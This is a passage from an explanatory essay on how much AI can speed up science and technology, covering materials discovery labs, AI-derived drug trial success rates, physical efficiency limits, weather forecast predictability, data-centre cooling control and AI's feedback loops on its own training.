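| Made by somebody | 736, by other laboratories | 36, none of them new according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Shown to be useful | None by 2024, according to Cheetham and Seshadri | Not tested |

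The A-Lab did produce useful evidence about why predictions fail. Only 30% of its 353 recipes produced the target material, which suggests that identifying a stable crystal is much easier than working out how to make it. The planning program found working recipes for six targets after the first recipes had yielded none of the material. Of the 17 targets that the laboratory never made, 11 failed because the reactions were too slow, and people later made two of those by regrinding the powder and heating it further. A target's predicted stability showed no clear relation to whether the robots could make it. Such a relation would be hard to detect because all the targets were stable or nearly so, but the result suggests that predicting more stable crystals won't help much at this stage.

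### Materials that somebody has made and measured

Microsoft's MatterGen, published in *Nature* in 2025, went further than GNoME by proposing crystals with a requested property. The team asked for a material with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. Its partners in Shenzhen made one of the proposals, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and measured 169, which is fairly close for a first attempt. But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt has since argued that the oxide is a disordered compound known since the 1970s and that MatterGen's training data included it.

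Newer methods put more chemistry into the model. In MIT's CrysVCD (crystal generator with valence-constrained design), a small language model first writes a chemical formula whose electric charges balance, such as one zirconium ion with a charge of +4 and two oxygen ions with −2 each. A diffusion model then arranges the atoms. Writing the formula takes four or five steps and arranging the atoms takes about a thousand, so rejecting impossible formulas at the start saves a lot of computing.

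*AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* (Winn, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of the CrysVCD model's designs passed a strict stability test. The test checks the crystal's vibrations to see whether a small push on the atoms would lower the energy, in which case the structure will collapse into a different one. The preprint *Enhancing Materials Discovery with Valence Constrained Design in Generative Modeling* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure as 68%, up from 49% before further training on examples of stable and unstable crystals. On a separate energy test, 85% of the designs passed.

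These percentages describe calculations, so they are not comparable with the A-Lab's 63%. They also depend on a generous threshold, since Cheng and colleagues accept crystals up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, ten times the A-Lab's margin. In the preprint, a learned model called MatterSim both labelled the extra training crystals and scored the results. CrysVCD may therefore have learned partly to make crystals that MatterSim overrates, like the design searches that exploit a surrogate's errors. One design, a form of germanium carbide, is predicted to conduct heat somewhat better than silicon, which would be useful for cooling chips if somebody can make it and measurements confirm the prediction.

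Winn acknowledges that being able to generate millions of designs in minutes hasn't led to a big increase in new materials in products such as chips and rockets. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) says that "Prediction does not equate discovery" and suggests using automated laboratories to close the gap.

Those laboratories have improved. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, though a jammed rack or a spilled sample can still stop the work until a student logs in. The original A-Lab handled powders in open air, which ruled out many promising battery materials. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) presents a version inside a sealed chamber for compounds that air would spoil. This version also measures electrochemical properties as well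 as structure, so it can begin to test whether a material is useful.

Several other automated laboratories opened or reported results in 2026. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) describes a laboratory that searches hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions. Attwood's *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (2026) reports on another at the University of Nottingham. In Shenzhen, a two-armed robot has helped develop magnetic microspheres, black phosphorus and lithium iron phosphate, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *Shenzhen's AI robot scientist speeds up key materials research* (2026). Lithium iron phosphate has been used in batteries for years, so the robot's contribution there must be a better way to make it. The newspaper gives sales figures for the team's technology but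 does not compare it with what buyers could get before.

The clearest gains come from improving how people use a material they already have. In 2020 Peter Attia and colleagues searched 224 ten-minute charging schedules for those that would wear out a lithium-ion battery most slowly. A model predicted each battery's lifetime from its first 100 cycles, and Bayesian optimisation chose which schedules to test next. The search took 16 days, whereas running every battery to the end of its life would have taken more than 500. The team then confirmed the best schedules with full-length tests. The shortcut worked because the model could learn from earlier experiments that had run similar batteries until they failed.

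A widely quoted 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student reported that AI had greatly increased discoveries in a company's materials laboratory. MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the paper's data, so the figures cannot be used as evidence.

### How often AI-derived medicines pass their trials

Chemists can usually make a small drug molecule and confirm its structure, so in medicine fewer designs fail at that point. Predicting what the molecule will do in a person is much harder. Researchers choose a target, usually a protein that seems to drive a disease, and look for a molecule that changes how it behaves. AI can help with both steps. AlphaFold, for example, may predict the protein's shape, but researchers can't tell from the shape whether blocking the protein will help a patient.

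After tests in cells and animals, a candidate goes through three phases of trials in people and then a regulator's review:

| Stage | Usual participants | What it tests | Usual success rate | AI-derived drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20–100, often healthy volunteers | Safety, dose and how the body handles the drug | 52% | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Signs of benefit, best dose, common side effects | 29% | 4 of 10 (40%) |
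| Phase III | Hundreds to thousands of patients | Benefit compared with a placebo or existing treatment | 58% | Too few to count |
| Review | None | Whether the evidence justifies approval | 91% | Too few to count |

The usual success rates come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), an American trade group that tracked drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. Multiplying them together gives 7.9%, so about one in 13 drugs that enter trials reaches the market. The AI figures come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), in which Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the drugs of companies built around AI up to the end of 2023.

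The Phase I difference looks real. With 21 successes in 24, the underlying rate probably lies between 69% and 96%, well above the usual 52%. AI may have become good at avoiding molecules that are toxic or that the body handles badly, because there are plenty of past examples from which to predict these problems. But the comparison has weaknesses. BIO counts a drug as a failure whenever its owner drops it, even for lack of money, and the other count may treat such cases differently. Some of the AI companies' candidates were also existing drugs with a new use, which were already known to be reasonably safe.

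In Phase II, which eliminates the most drugs, the success rate is not clearly different from usual. Four successes in ten are consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from 17% to 69%, which includes the usual 29%. A Phase II trial is often the first good test of whether the target matters in human disease. If it doesn't, even a perfectly designed molecule will fail. There is no simulator of a sick person to test designs on, and mice are often a poor substitute.

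### Rentosertib, zasocitinib and other advanced drugs

Rentosertib is the best test so far of a drug for which AI helped choose both the target and the molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, was looking for a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. One AI system ranked possible targets and identified a protein called TNIK, which nobody had tried as a target for this disease. Another generated molecules to block it. Insilico says it made fewer than 80 molecules and had its candidate in about 18 months.

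In *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported the drug's first trial in patients. The trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, with 17 or 18 people in each group. Its main aim was to assess safety. Between 72% and 83% of the patients on the drug had at least one side effect or other medical problem, compared with 71% on the placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping the drug.

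The hopeful result concerned forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. The difference is 119 millilitres, but from the published margins of error it could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 250. A common rule of thumb gives the number of patients needed to detect a difference reliably:

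*patients per group = 16 × (spread between patients ÷ difference between groups)²*

The spread in this trial, measured as a standard deviation, was roughly 195 millilitres. A trial designed to detect a difference of 119 millilitres would therefore need about 43 patients in each group, more than twice as many as this one had. The result is a good reason to run a larger and longer trial, but it doesn't establish that rentosertib works.

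Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has got further. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that the drug had succeeded in two Phase III trials. After 16 weeks, more than half of the patients taking it had at least 90% less psoriasis by the standard score, and about 30% had completely clear skin. Takeda said it would apply for approval.

AI had a narrower role in zasocitinib than in rentosertib. Biologists already knew that blocking zasocitinib's target, the protein TYK2, helps people with psoriasis, and another company's TYK2 drug, deucravacitinib, reached the market in 2022. The biotechnology firm Nimbus and the software company Schrödinger designed zasocitinib to block TYK2 without affecting similar proteins. They relied heavily on simulations of how tightly each molecule would bind, and used machine learning to extend those calculations to more candidates. Zasocitinib is therefore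 good evidence for computational design, but only partly for AI. Comparing it with deucravacitinib, rather than with a placebo, is the right way to judge how much the design method gained.

| Drug | Disease | What AI or computing did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib | Covid-19 | Suggested a new use for an arthritis drug | Approved in the US in 2022; cut deaths by 13% in a large British trial |
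| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped to design a molecule for a known target | Succeeded in Phase III |
| Zovegalisib | Breast cancer | Simulated the target's movements to guide the design | Entered Phase III in 2025 |
| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | Ranked targets and proposed molecules | Encouraging but small Phase II trial |
| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Picked out an existing compound from images of cells | Dropped in 2025 after early signs of benefit faded |

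In these cases, development went furthest where AI had the least biology to discover. Researchers at the British company BenevolentAI suggested baricitinib in February 2020 after using AI to search the medical literature. The drug's maker could start trials within months because doctors were already prescribing it for arthritis. With five drugs, this pattern could easily be chance, but it fits the Phase I and Phase II figures. AI seems better at finding suitable molecules than at finding out what causes a disease.

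### How much time AI could save

Suppose a successful drug programme takes ten years: three for discovery, one for Phase I, two for Phase II, three for Phase III and one for review. If AI halves discovery, the drug arrives a year and a half sooner, a saving of 15%. Even instant discovery would save only 30%. This is another example of the weak-links problem, because AI hasn't improved clinical trials.

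But that calculation covers only a drug that succeeds. Suppose a company works on one drug at a time and starts again whenever one fails. At the usual success rates, it will begin about 13 programmes for each approval. Most end early, but each takes three years of discovery first.

| Change | Length of a successful programme | Drugs entering trials per approval | Average years of work per approval |
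|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 12.7 | 71 |
| Discovery takes half as long | 8.5 years | 12.7 | 52 |
| Phase II success rate doubles to 58% | 10 years | 6.4 | 39 |
| Both | 8.5 years | 6.4 | 29 |
| Every drug succeeds | 10 years | 1 | 10 |

Doubling the success rate in Phase II saves 32 years of work per approval, while halving the time spent on discovery saves 19. Doubling the success rate also saves more money than the table suggests, because a year of trials costs much more than a year of most laboratory work. Companies run many programmes at once, so they would get more approved drugs from the same budget, not a shorter wait for any one drug.

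Optimists therefore put most of their hopes in better drugs rather than faster discovery. Amodei adds that trials are slow partly because so many drugs barely work, which makes their benefits hard to detect. The formula for trial size supports this, since doubling a drug's benefit cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter. Recruiting patients often takes longer than treating them, so a smaller trial can finish sooner. A larger benefit doesn't shorten the follow-up, though. A trial testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years still takes five years, unless doctors accept an earlier measurement in place of heart attacks.

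There is good evidence that choosing better targets raises the success rate of drugs. Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market when human genetics linked the target to the disease. That advantage came from genetic data and didn't require AI, but it shows that many failures are predictable. AI could help predict them if it can find similar clues in other data.

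As more trials finish, it should become clear whether AI has begun to raise the Phase II success rate, which is usually 29%. About 20 completed programmes would probably be enough to detect a doubling. Detecting a rise to 40%, the rate in Jayatunga and colleagues' count, would take about 140.

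## How much room physical laws leave

No law of physics requires twelve in thirteen drugs to fail, so better knowledge of disease could raise the success rate a great deal. For some other technologies, physical laws set a limit that engineers can calculate in advance and that no design tool can overcome. Dividing that limit by today's best result gives the largest factor by which the technology could still improve.

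| Technology | Performance measure | Best today | Limit | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbine | Share of the wind's energy captured | About 50% | 59.3% (Betz) | 1.2 |
| Gas power plant | Share of the fuel's energy turned into electricity | 64.2% | About 85% (Carnot) | 1.3 |
| Single-layer solar cell | Share of sunlight turned into electricity | 29.1% | 33.7% (Shockley-Queisser) | 1.2 |
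| Computer chip | Operations per joule of energy | About 10¹³ | About 3 × 10¹⁹ (Landauer) | About 3 million |

However well AI searches, it can't make a wind turbine, a gas plant or a single-layer solar cell even 1.5 times as efficient.

### Wind, gas and sunlight

A wind turbine takes energy from air by slowing it down. If it took nearly all the energy, slow air would pile up behind the blades and push the oncoming wind around them, so the best turbine lets some of the energy through. Let *u* be the speed of the air well behind the turbine, as a share of its speed in front. Then:

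*share of energy captured = ½ × (1 + u) × (1 − u²)*

A wind turbine can capture at most 16/27, or 59.3%, of the wind's energy, and it reaches that limit when the air leaves at a third of its original speed. If the air leaves at half its original speed, the share is 56%. Large modern turbines capture 45 to 50% at the wind speeds that suit them best.

The most efficient gas plants burn fuel to drive one turbine, then use the leftover heat to make steam for another. For any engine that runs on heat, the Carnot limit is:

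*highest efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the surroundings ÷ temperature of the hot gas)*

If the gas enters the turbine at about 1,600°C (1,873 K) and the surroundings are at 15°C (288 K), the Carnot limit on efficiency is 85%. A new alloy that could withstand 2,000°C would raise the limit only to 87%. Kelsall, in *Siemens’ large gas turbine breaks world record for combined cycle efficiency*, gives the record efficiency as 64.2%, which the Keadby 2 power station in England reached in May 2024.

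The practical limit is below 85%, because Carnot's formula assumes that the engine takes in all its heat at the top temperature and runs infinitely slowly. In *Reverion power plant achieves world record efficiency* (2025), Hartmut Spliethoff of the Technical University of Munich puts the accepted ceiling for such plants at around 65%. Progress has been slow, as expected so close to a limit. According to *Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant* (2011), a Siemens plant in Bavaria reached 60.75% that year. Over the next thirteen years, the industry cut the fuel needed for each unit of electricity by about 5%. The turbine maker GE said in 2016 that a gain of 1% normally takes ten years of development, so the industry improved faster than GE's estimate.

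Solar cells lose energy because sunlight contains photons of many different energies. A semiconductor absorbs only photons above a threshold called the band gap, which for silicon is 1.1 electronvolts (eV). An infrared photon with 0.9 eV passes straight through. A blue photon with 2.7 eV gives the cell at most 1.1 eV, and the rest becomes heat. A material with a lower threshold catches more photons but gets less from each, so there is a best compromise. William Shockley and Hans Queisser worked it out in 1961, allowing for the light that even a perfect cell must give off. The efficiency is:

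*efficiency = current × voltage ÷ power of the sunlight*

In the standard test, each square centimetre of a solar cell receives 100 milliwatts of sunlight. A perfect cell with the best band gap would produce about 34 milliamperes at just under 1 volt, which is 33.7% of the power received.

NLR's *Best Research-Cell Efficiencies* (2026), a chart from an American government laboratory, gives the record for a single layer in ordinary sunlight as 29.1%, in gallium arsenide. Silicon is even closer to its limit, which is lower than the ideal material's, at 29.4% according to a paper cited in *Highlights of mainstream solar cell efficiencies in 2025*. The Chinese company Longi has made a large silicon cell with an efficiency of 28.1%, according to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026), so silicon's headroom is only a factor of 1.05.

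### Millions of times more for chips

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

*minimum energy = k × T × ln 2*

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) notes that experimenters have come close to this minimum by moving a single particle with laser light.

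Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) turns this into a limit for chips:

1. One joule is enough for at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.
2. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits. Allowing a little more for intermediate results gives about 10 erasures.
3. The limit is therefore 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.
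4. Chips in early 2025 managed about 10¹³, or 10 trillion.
5. The headroom is 3 million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

The figure for today's chips is sound. NVIDIA lists the computing speed of a 100-megawatt data centre built with its Vera Rubin chips, which works out to 7 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, or 14 trillion 4-bit operations. Both numbers are based on peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach.

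The figure of ten erasures per operation is a guess, and Forethought calls the whole estimate a rough research note. Real circuits erase many more bits while computing an answer. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that even a highly optimised chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for one 4-bit operation. If an 8-bit operation had to erase 1,000 bits, the headroom would fall from 3 million to 30,000.

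The need for reliability and speed also makes it hard to get near Landauer's limit. A bit held in place by so little energy would often flip at random, and Ho and colleagues think that storing it reliably takes 10 to 100 times as much. According to *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026), only an infinitely slow computation could reach the limit. Cooling the chip lowers the minimum energy per erasure, but by Carnot's reasoning even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy the chip saved.

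About two of the 6.5 orders of magnitude could be gained with present chip technology. Ho and colleagues added up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them, and their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with Nvidia's H100 chip, they assumed that a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which left room for a 207-fold improvement. The inputs are very uncertain. For example, the shortest practical wire per transistor could be anything from 12.5 to 190 nanometres. One standard deviation either way gives a range of improvement from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

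Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics chips. At that pace, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years. If AI sped up progress tenfold, the same improvement would take about two years, and engineers would then need a different kind of chip to improve efficiency further.

One candidate is a reversible computer, which avoids erasing information. If a computer adds two numbers and keeps only the sum, 8, it can't recover them, but if it also keeps one of the numbers, it can work out the other. A computer that always kept enough information to run backwards would have no minimum energy per operation, so the 6.5 orders of magnitude would no longer be a ceiling. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in the 1970s that any computation can be done this way, though it takes extra steps and memory. But circuits that recover their energy have to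 switch gradually, and Ho and colleagues left them out because they would require a substantial redesign.

The room for improvement also depends on what people count. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy use of today's hardware at 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times the minimum, because it counts each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model produces. Producing a token takes about a trillion operations, nearly all of which count as waste in this comparison. That may be right in principle, but nobody knows how to generate good text with only a few bit erasures per token.

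### How far ahead anyone can forecast

A forecast can fail even when the model is perfect, because nobody can measure the starting conditions perfectly and the errors grow. If they double at a steady rate, then:

*useful days = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)*

Suppose that temperature errors double every 1.5 days and that a forecast becomes useless once they reach 8°C.

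| Error at the start | Length of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.25°C | 7.5 days |
| 0.025°C | 12.5 days |
| 0.0025°C | 17.5 days |
| 0.00025°C | 22.5 days |

Each tenfold improvement in measurement extends a weather forecast by five days, because an error one-tenth as large needs 3.3 more doublings to grow as large. A two-month forecast would require measuring temperatures to within a hundred-billionth of a degree.

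The real atmosphere may be harder still to predict. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that smaller errors grow faster, since a mistake about one cloud can double in far less time than a mistake about a whole storm system. If the first tenfold improvement in measurement added five days to a forecast, and each later one added half as much as the one before, all of them together could never add more than ten days. Researchers call this limit the real butterfly effect, and it is the main reason for thinking that day-by-day forecasts can't reach much beyond two weeks.

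Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, a learned weather model from Google DeepMind. Using past dates, they repeatedly adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions to bring its forecasts closer to the weather that actually followed. This reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86% across 732 forecasts from 2020. When they adjusted 61 forecasts to fit 32 days of weather, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard.

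GraphCast can therefore follow the real weather for almost a month from the right starting point, but forecasters would have to find that point without knowing the future. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone can, and it would probably take extraordinary precision. They stopped at 14 days when they used ordinary 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven digits, because longer forecasts needed ever finer adjustments. They had to switch to 64-bit numbers for the 32-day runs.

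Some of the adjustments corrected faults in GraphCast rather than errors in the weather data. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to another learned model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which may explain some of the difference.

Learned models may also be easier to predict than the atmosphere they imitate. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these models lack the real butterfly effect, and traced this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. The models learn the average effect of these processes on large-scale weather, but not the fast-growing errors that come with them.

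Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the 24-hour network's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days, and that tiny changes to the starting conditions grew slowly. The 1-hour network's forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, and tiny changes grew rapidly, somewhat as they do in a physics model. Part of that loss may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each with its own error. But the researchers saw the same pattern in a much simpler artificial system, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, predicted them about seven times as accurately as one trained on all the data.

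They also trained networks to work out earlier weather from later weather, which should be practically impossible because friction and mixing destroy information about the past. Their network still had some skill up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. This is further evidence that the networks have learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one.

Vonich and Hakim draw a different conclusion from the missing butterfly effect. Their adjusted forecasts matched the real weather, not just another run of GraphCast, so they suspect that small-scale errors matter less to large-scale weather than Lorenz thought. The question is still open. They cite a 2019 study in which cutting starting errors to a tenth of their present size would extend forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. That is a headroom of about 1.6 over the roughly nine days for the learned models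 here. If the 27.5 days are achievable in practice, the headroom is about 3. Both are small compared with the headroom of chips, though a few more days' warning of a storm could be very valuable.

### New designs have new limits

Each of these limits applies to one kind of design, and engineers can sometimes get past it by switching to another. A tandem solar cell has two layers. In the most common new type, the top layer is perovskite, a family of crystals that manufacturers can deposit as a thin film. It absorbs the high-energy photons, and the silicon underneath absorbs many of the rest. pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026) reports a record above the 33.7% limit for one layer. The limit for this type of tandem is about 43%, so the headroom is again a factor of 1.2. Adding more layers raises efficiency further, and NLR lists a record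 of 39.5% in ordinary sunlight for cells with three or more.

Fuel cells get past the Carnot limit for turbines in a similar way, by turning fuel into electricity chemically instead of burning it. The German company Reverion says its container-sized plant has reached 74.2% efficiency, ten percentage points above the best gas plant. No power plant can turn more than 100% of its fuel's energy into electricity, so efficiency can rise by at most another factor of 1.35.

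A new chip design can change which part of the work sets the minimum energy. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) analyses networks that compute by letting a physical system settle into a low-energy state. The minimum energy these networks need depends on how much information they must store, not on how much arithmetic they do.

When a design is near its physical limit, an AI tool that tunes it can improve it only a little, and further progress depends on inventing a different design. An optimiser that tunes the blades of a gas turbine, for example, will never turn it into a fuel cell. Inventing a new design is closer to the work Amodei expects from AI systems that act as researchers.

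### What happened to solar prices

A technology can be close to its limit on efficiency and still have much room to improve in cost, lifetime or reliability. According to Our World in Data, the inflation-adjusted price of solar panels fell about 280-fold, from about $106 per watt in 1976 to 38 cents in 2019. By 2024, Chinese panels sold for around 10 cents per watt. Over the same half-century, the efficiency of the best silicon cells roughly doubled. If nothing else had improved, the price per watt would have fallen only by about half.

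The rest came from cheaper silicon, thinner slices of it, less waste and much bigger factories. Goksin Kavlak and colleagues at MIT estimated in 2018 that better efficiency accounted for almost a quarter of the fall between 1980 and 2012, more than any other single change in the panels or their manufacture. Very little of this progress involved machine learning, so although it is evidence of how much room there was for improvement, it doesn't show how much AI can contribute.

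The most efficient solar cells are made from materials such as gallium arsenide. They are expensive and mostly power satellites, where a high output from a small area justifies the price (SolarQuarter, 2020). Perovskite cells use cheap ingredients, but they wear out faster than silicon cells, and their efficiency falls as they get bigger. pv magazine reports an efficiency of 28.0% for a perovskite cell of 0.05 square centimetres, but only 19.3% for a panel of 0.72 square metres. No law of physics explains a gap that large, so it is an engineering problem. There are many recipes to try, but testing how long a panel lasts is as slow as testing how long a battery lasts.

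Wind turbines have also become more powerful without capturing a much larger share of the wind's energy. The turbines at Vindeby in Denmark, the first offshore wind farm, produced up to 0.45 megawatts each in 1991. Vestas now sells a turbine rated at 15 megawatts. Its rotor is almost seven times as wide, so it sweeps about 45 times the area.

Chips may have plenty of room to improve on one measure, such as energy use, without gaining much on another, such as cost. Using 2023 prices, Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost $30,000 to buy and about $3,000 in electricity over five years. A chip that used no energy would have cut the combined bill by only 9%, although it would help a company that can't get enough power for its data centre. Constantin points out in *The Transistor Cliff* that the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011, even though transistors kept shrinking. Shrinking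 also has a physical limit, because random heat motion may start to switch a silicon transistor on and off if the part that controls the current gets shorter than about 4 or 5 nanometres.

### Where physics limits progress now

Gas turbines, wind-turbine rotors and ordinary silicon solar cells are already close to the physical limits on their efficiency. Day-by-day weather forecasts may also be fairly close to their limit. The energy efficiency of computing is still far from Landauer's limit, and the wires and transistors of present chips will stop improving long before they reach it.

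For many other technologies, nobody can calculate how much improvement physical laws allow. No formula gives the best possible treatment for lung fibrosis or the longest life a battery could have at an acceptable price. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists known limits on even a superhuman AI, including the speed of light, Landauer's limit and the finite precision of measurements. It acknowledges that these limits don't readily show whether such an AI could cure ageing or restore the climate.

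## Does the improvement feed on itself?

Physical limits determine how far a technology can improve, but the speed of improvement depends partly on whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find. This can happen when a machine learns from records of its own operation, or when AI improves the chips, programs and training methods used to make the next AI. Learning from operation tends to bring quick gains that then level off. Gains in AI's own tools could in principle keep speeding up, and people disagree about whether this has begun.

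### Learning to cool a data centre

Google's data centres are a good example of a machine learning from its own operation. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers then carry away. This equipment has a huge number of possible settings, and the best ones depend on the weather and on how hard the servers are working. Thousands of sensors had already recorded temperatures, pump speeds and power use. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe how they used the records:

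1. They trained a group of neural networks to predict the building's total energy use divided by that of its computers, a ratio called power usage effectiveness.
2. They trained two more groups to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the program could rule out settings likely to break operating limits.
3. The program recommended settings, and operators carried them out.

In a working data centre, this cut the energy used for cooling by 40% and the overhead, meaning all the energy that doesn't reach the computers, by 15%. If a data centre's overhead equals 12% of the energy its computers use, cutting that overhead by 15% reduces total electricity use by only 1.6%.

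Operators told Google that carrying out the recommendations took too much work, so the company let the program control the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. Meanwhile, the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. The program learned, for example, to save energy in winter by making colder water than usual.

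So running the plant produced data, which apparently helped the plant run better. But the 30% was measured against past performance, so it may include the effects of anything else that changed in those months.

Later tests in other buildings used a tougher baseline. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) alternated daily between their program and fixed rules from Trane, a cooling equipment maker. They ran each test for three months and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The program saved 9% of the cooling plant's energy on a university campus and 13% in a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. Engineers had tuned Trane's rules before the tests, so the savings over an ordinary plant would probably have been larger.

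The savings grew during the tests, but Luo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was software fixes, easier autumn weather or the program learning from more data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these were two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

In Canada, the telephone company TELUS and the Vector Institute, a research centre, tried a similar system. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) reports that the system reduced electricity use at small data centres by nearly 12% a year. Cooling uses about 40% of the energy at such sites, so if all the savings came from cooling, the system cut cooling energy by about 30%.

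### Why the savings level off

A plant's records cover only the settings somebody has already tried. Trane's rules always gave the same response to the same conditions, so many settings never changed in the records. A network could then predict energy use quite well from the weather and demand alone. Luo and colleagues found that such a network's predictions often didn't change when the settings did, which made it useless for choosing settings. They preferred to train on data from days when their own program was in control, but those days yielded only about 300 records each.

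Trying other settings is risky, because a data centre that overheats may fail. Gamble and Gao kept their program within a narrow operating range and had it discard any action whose effect it couldn't predict confidently. Luo and colleagues worked with 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the results. Limits like these make the plant safer, but they prevent a program from collecting data on settings that might be better.

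The program also removes the easiest waste first. Suppose a plant uses 100 units of energy and no controller could run it on fewer than 60. If each year's data lets the program remove half of the remaining waste, energy use falls to 80, then 70, 65 and 62.5. Each year brings as much new data as the last but only half the additional savings. On hot days with high demand, there may be little to save because the equipment has to run near full capacity. Some of the new data only helps the program keep up with changes in the plant, such as sensor drift and dirt building up in the heat exchangers.

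A more basic limit is that efficient cooling doesn't make the program better at learning. That requires AI to improve something used to make AI.

### One per cent of Gemini's training time

AlphaEvolve relies on Gemini models, and it has helped to train Gemini. By making one matrix multiplication step 23% faster, it shortened the whole training run by 1%. The gap between the two figures follows from a rule that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967:

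*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)*

Here *p* is the share of the total time that a step takes, and *s* is how many times as fast the step becomes. A step that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time. If this saves 1% of the total training time, the step must have taken about 5% of it, so even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5%.

The 5% estimate assumes that the whole saving came from this step and that the steps run one after another. Chips often calculate while they exchange data, so speeding up a calculation may save no time if the chips still have to wait for the data. The step could then have taken much more than 5% of the time. The 1% saving is also rounded. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the step's share was between 3% and 8%.

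The feedback from this one improvement is tiny. If Google used all the saved computing to run AlphaEvolve, and the results improved in proportion, the next 1% gain would become 1.01%. Because of the weak-links problem, AI would have to improve most of the steps in training, or most of the work of research, to speed itself up noticeably.

Gains can be much larger on code that people haven't tuned so heavily. Novikov and colleagues report that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Substrate, a company working on chip manufacturing, made its simulations several times as fast. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small store of quickly accessible data), work that had previously taken people months. If engineers' time is the bottleneck in AI research, saving months of it could matter more than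 saving 1% of a training run.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought divides AI's improvement of its own tools into three loops and estimates how far each could go. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts better software as extra computing power. For example, a training method that needs half as many operations for the same result doubles effective compute.

| Loop | What AI would improve | Estimated room |
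|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, training data and ways of using a finished model | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Designs of chips and of the machines that make them | About 2 with present technology, 6 near Landauer's limit |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with AI and robots building them | About 5 using energy captured on Earth, 9 more in space |

The software estimate starts from how efficiently people learn:

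1. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning.
2. Writing in March 2025, Forethought expected a future GPT-6 to need about 10²⁹ operations to train.
3. If each of those operations were as useful as one in a brain, GPT-6 would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which leaves 5 orders of magnitude.
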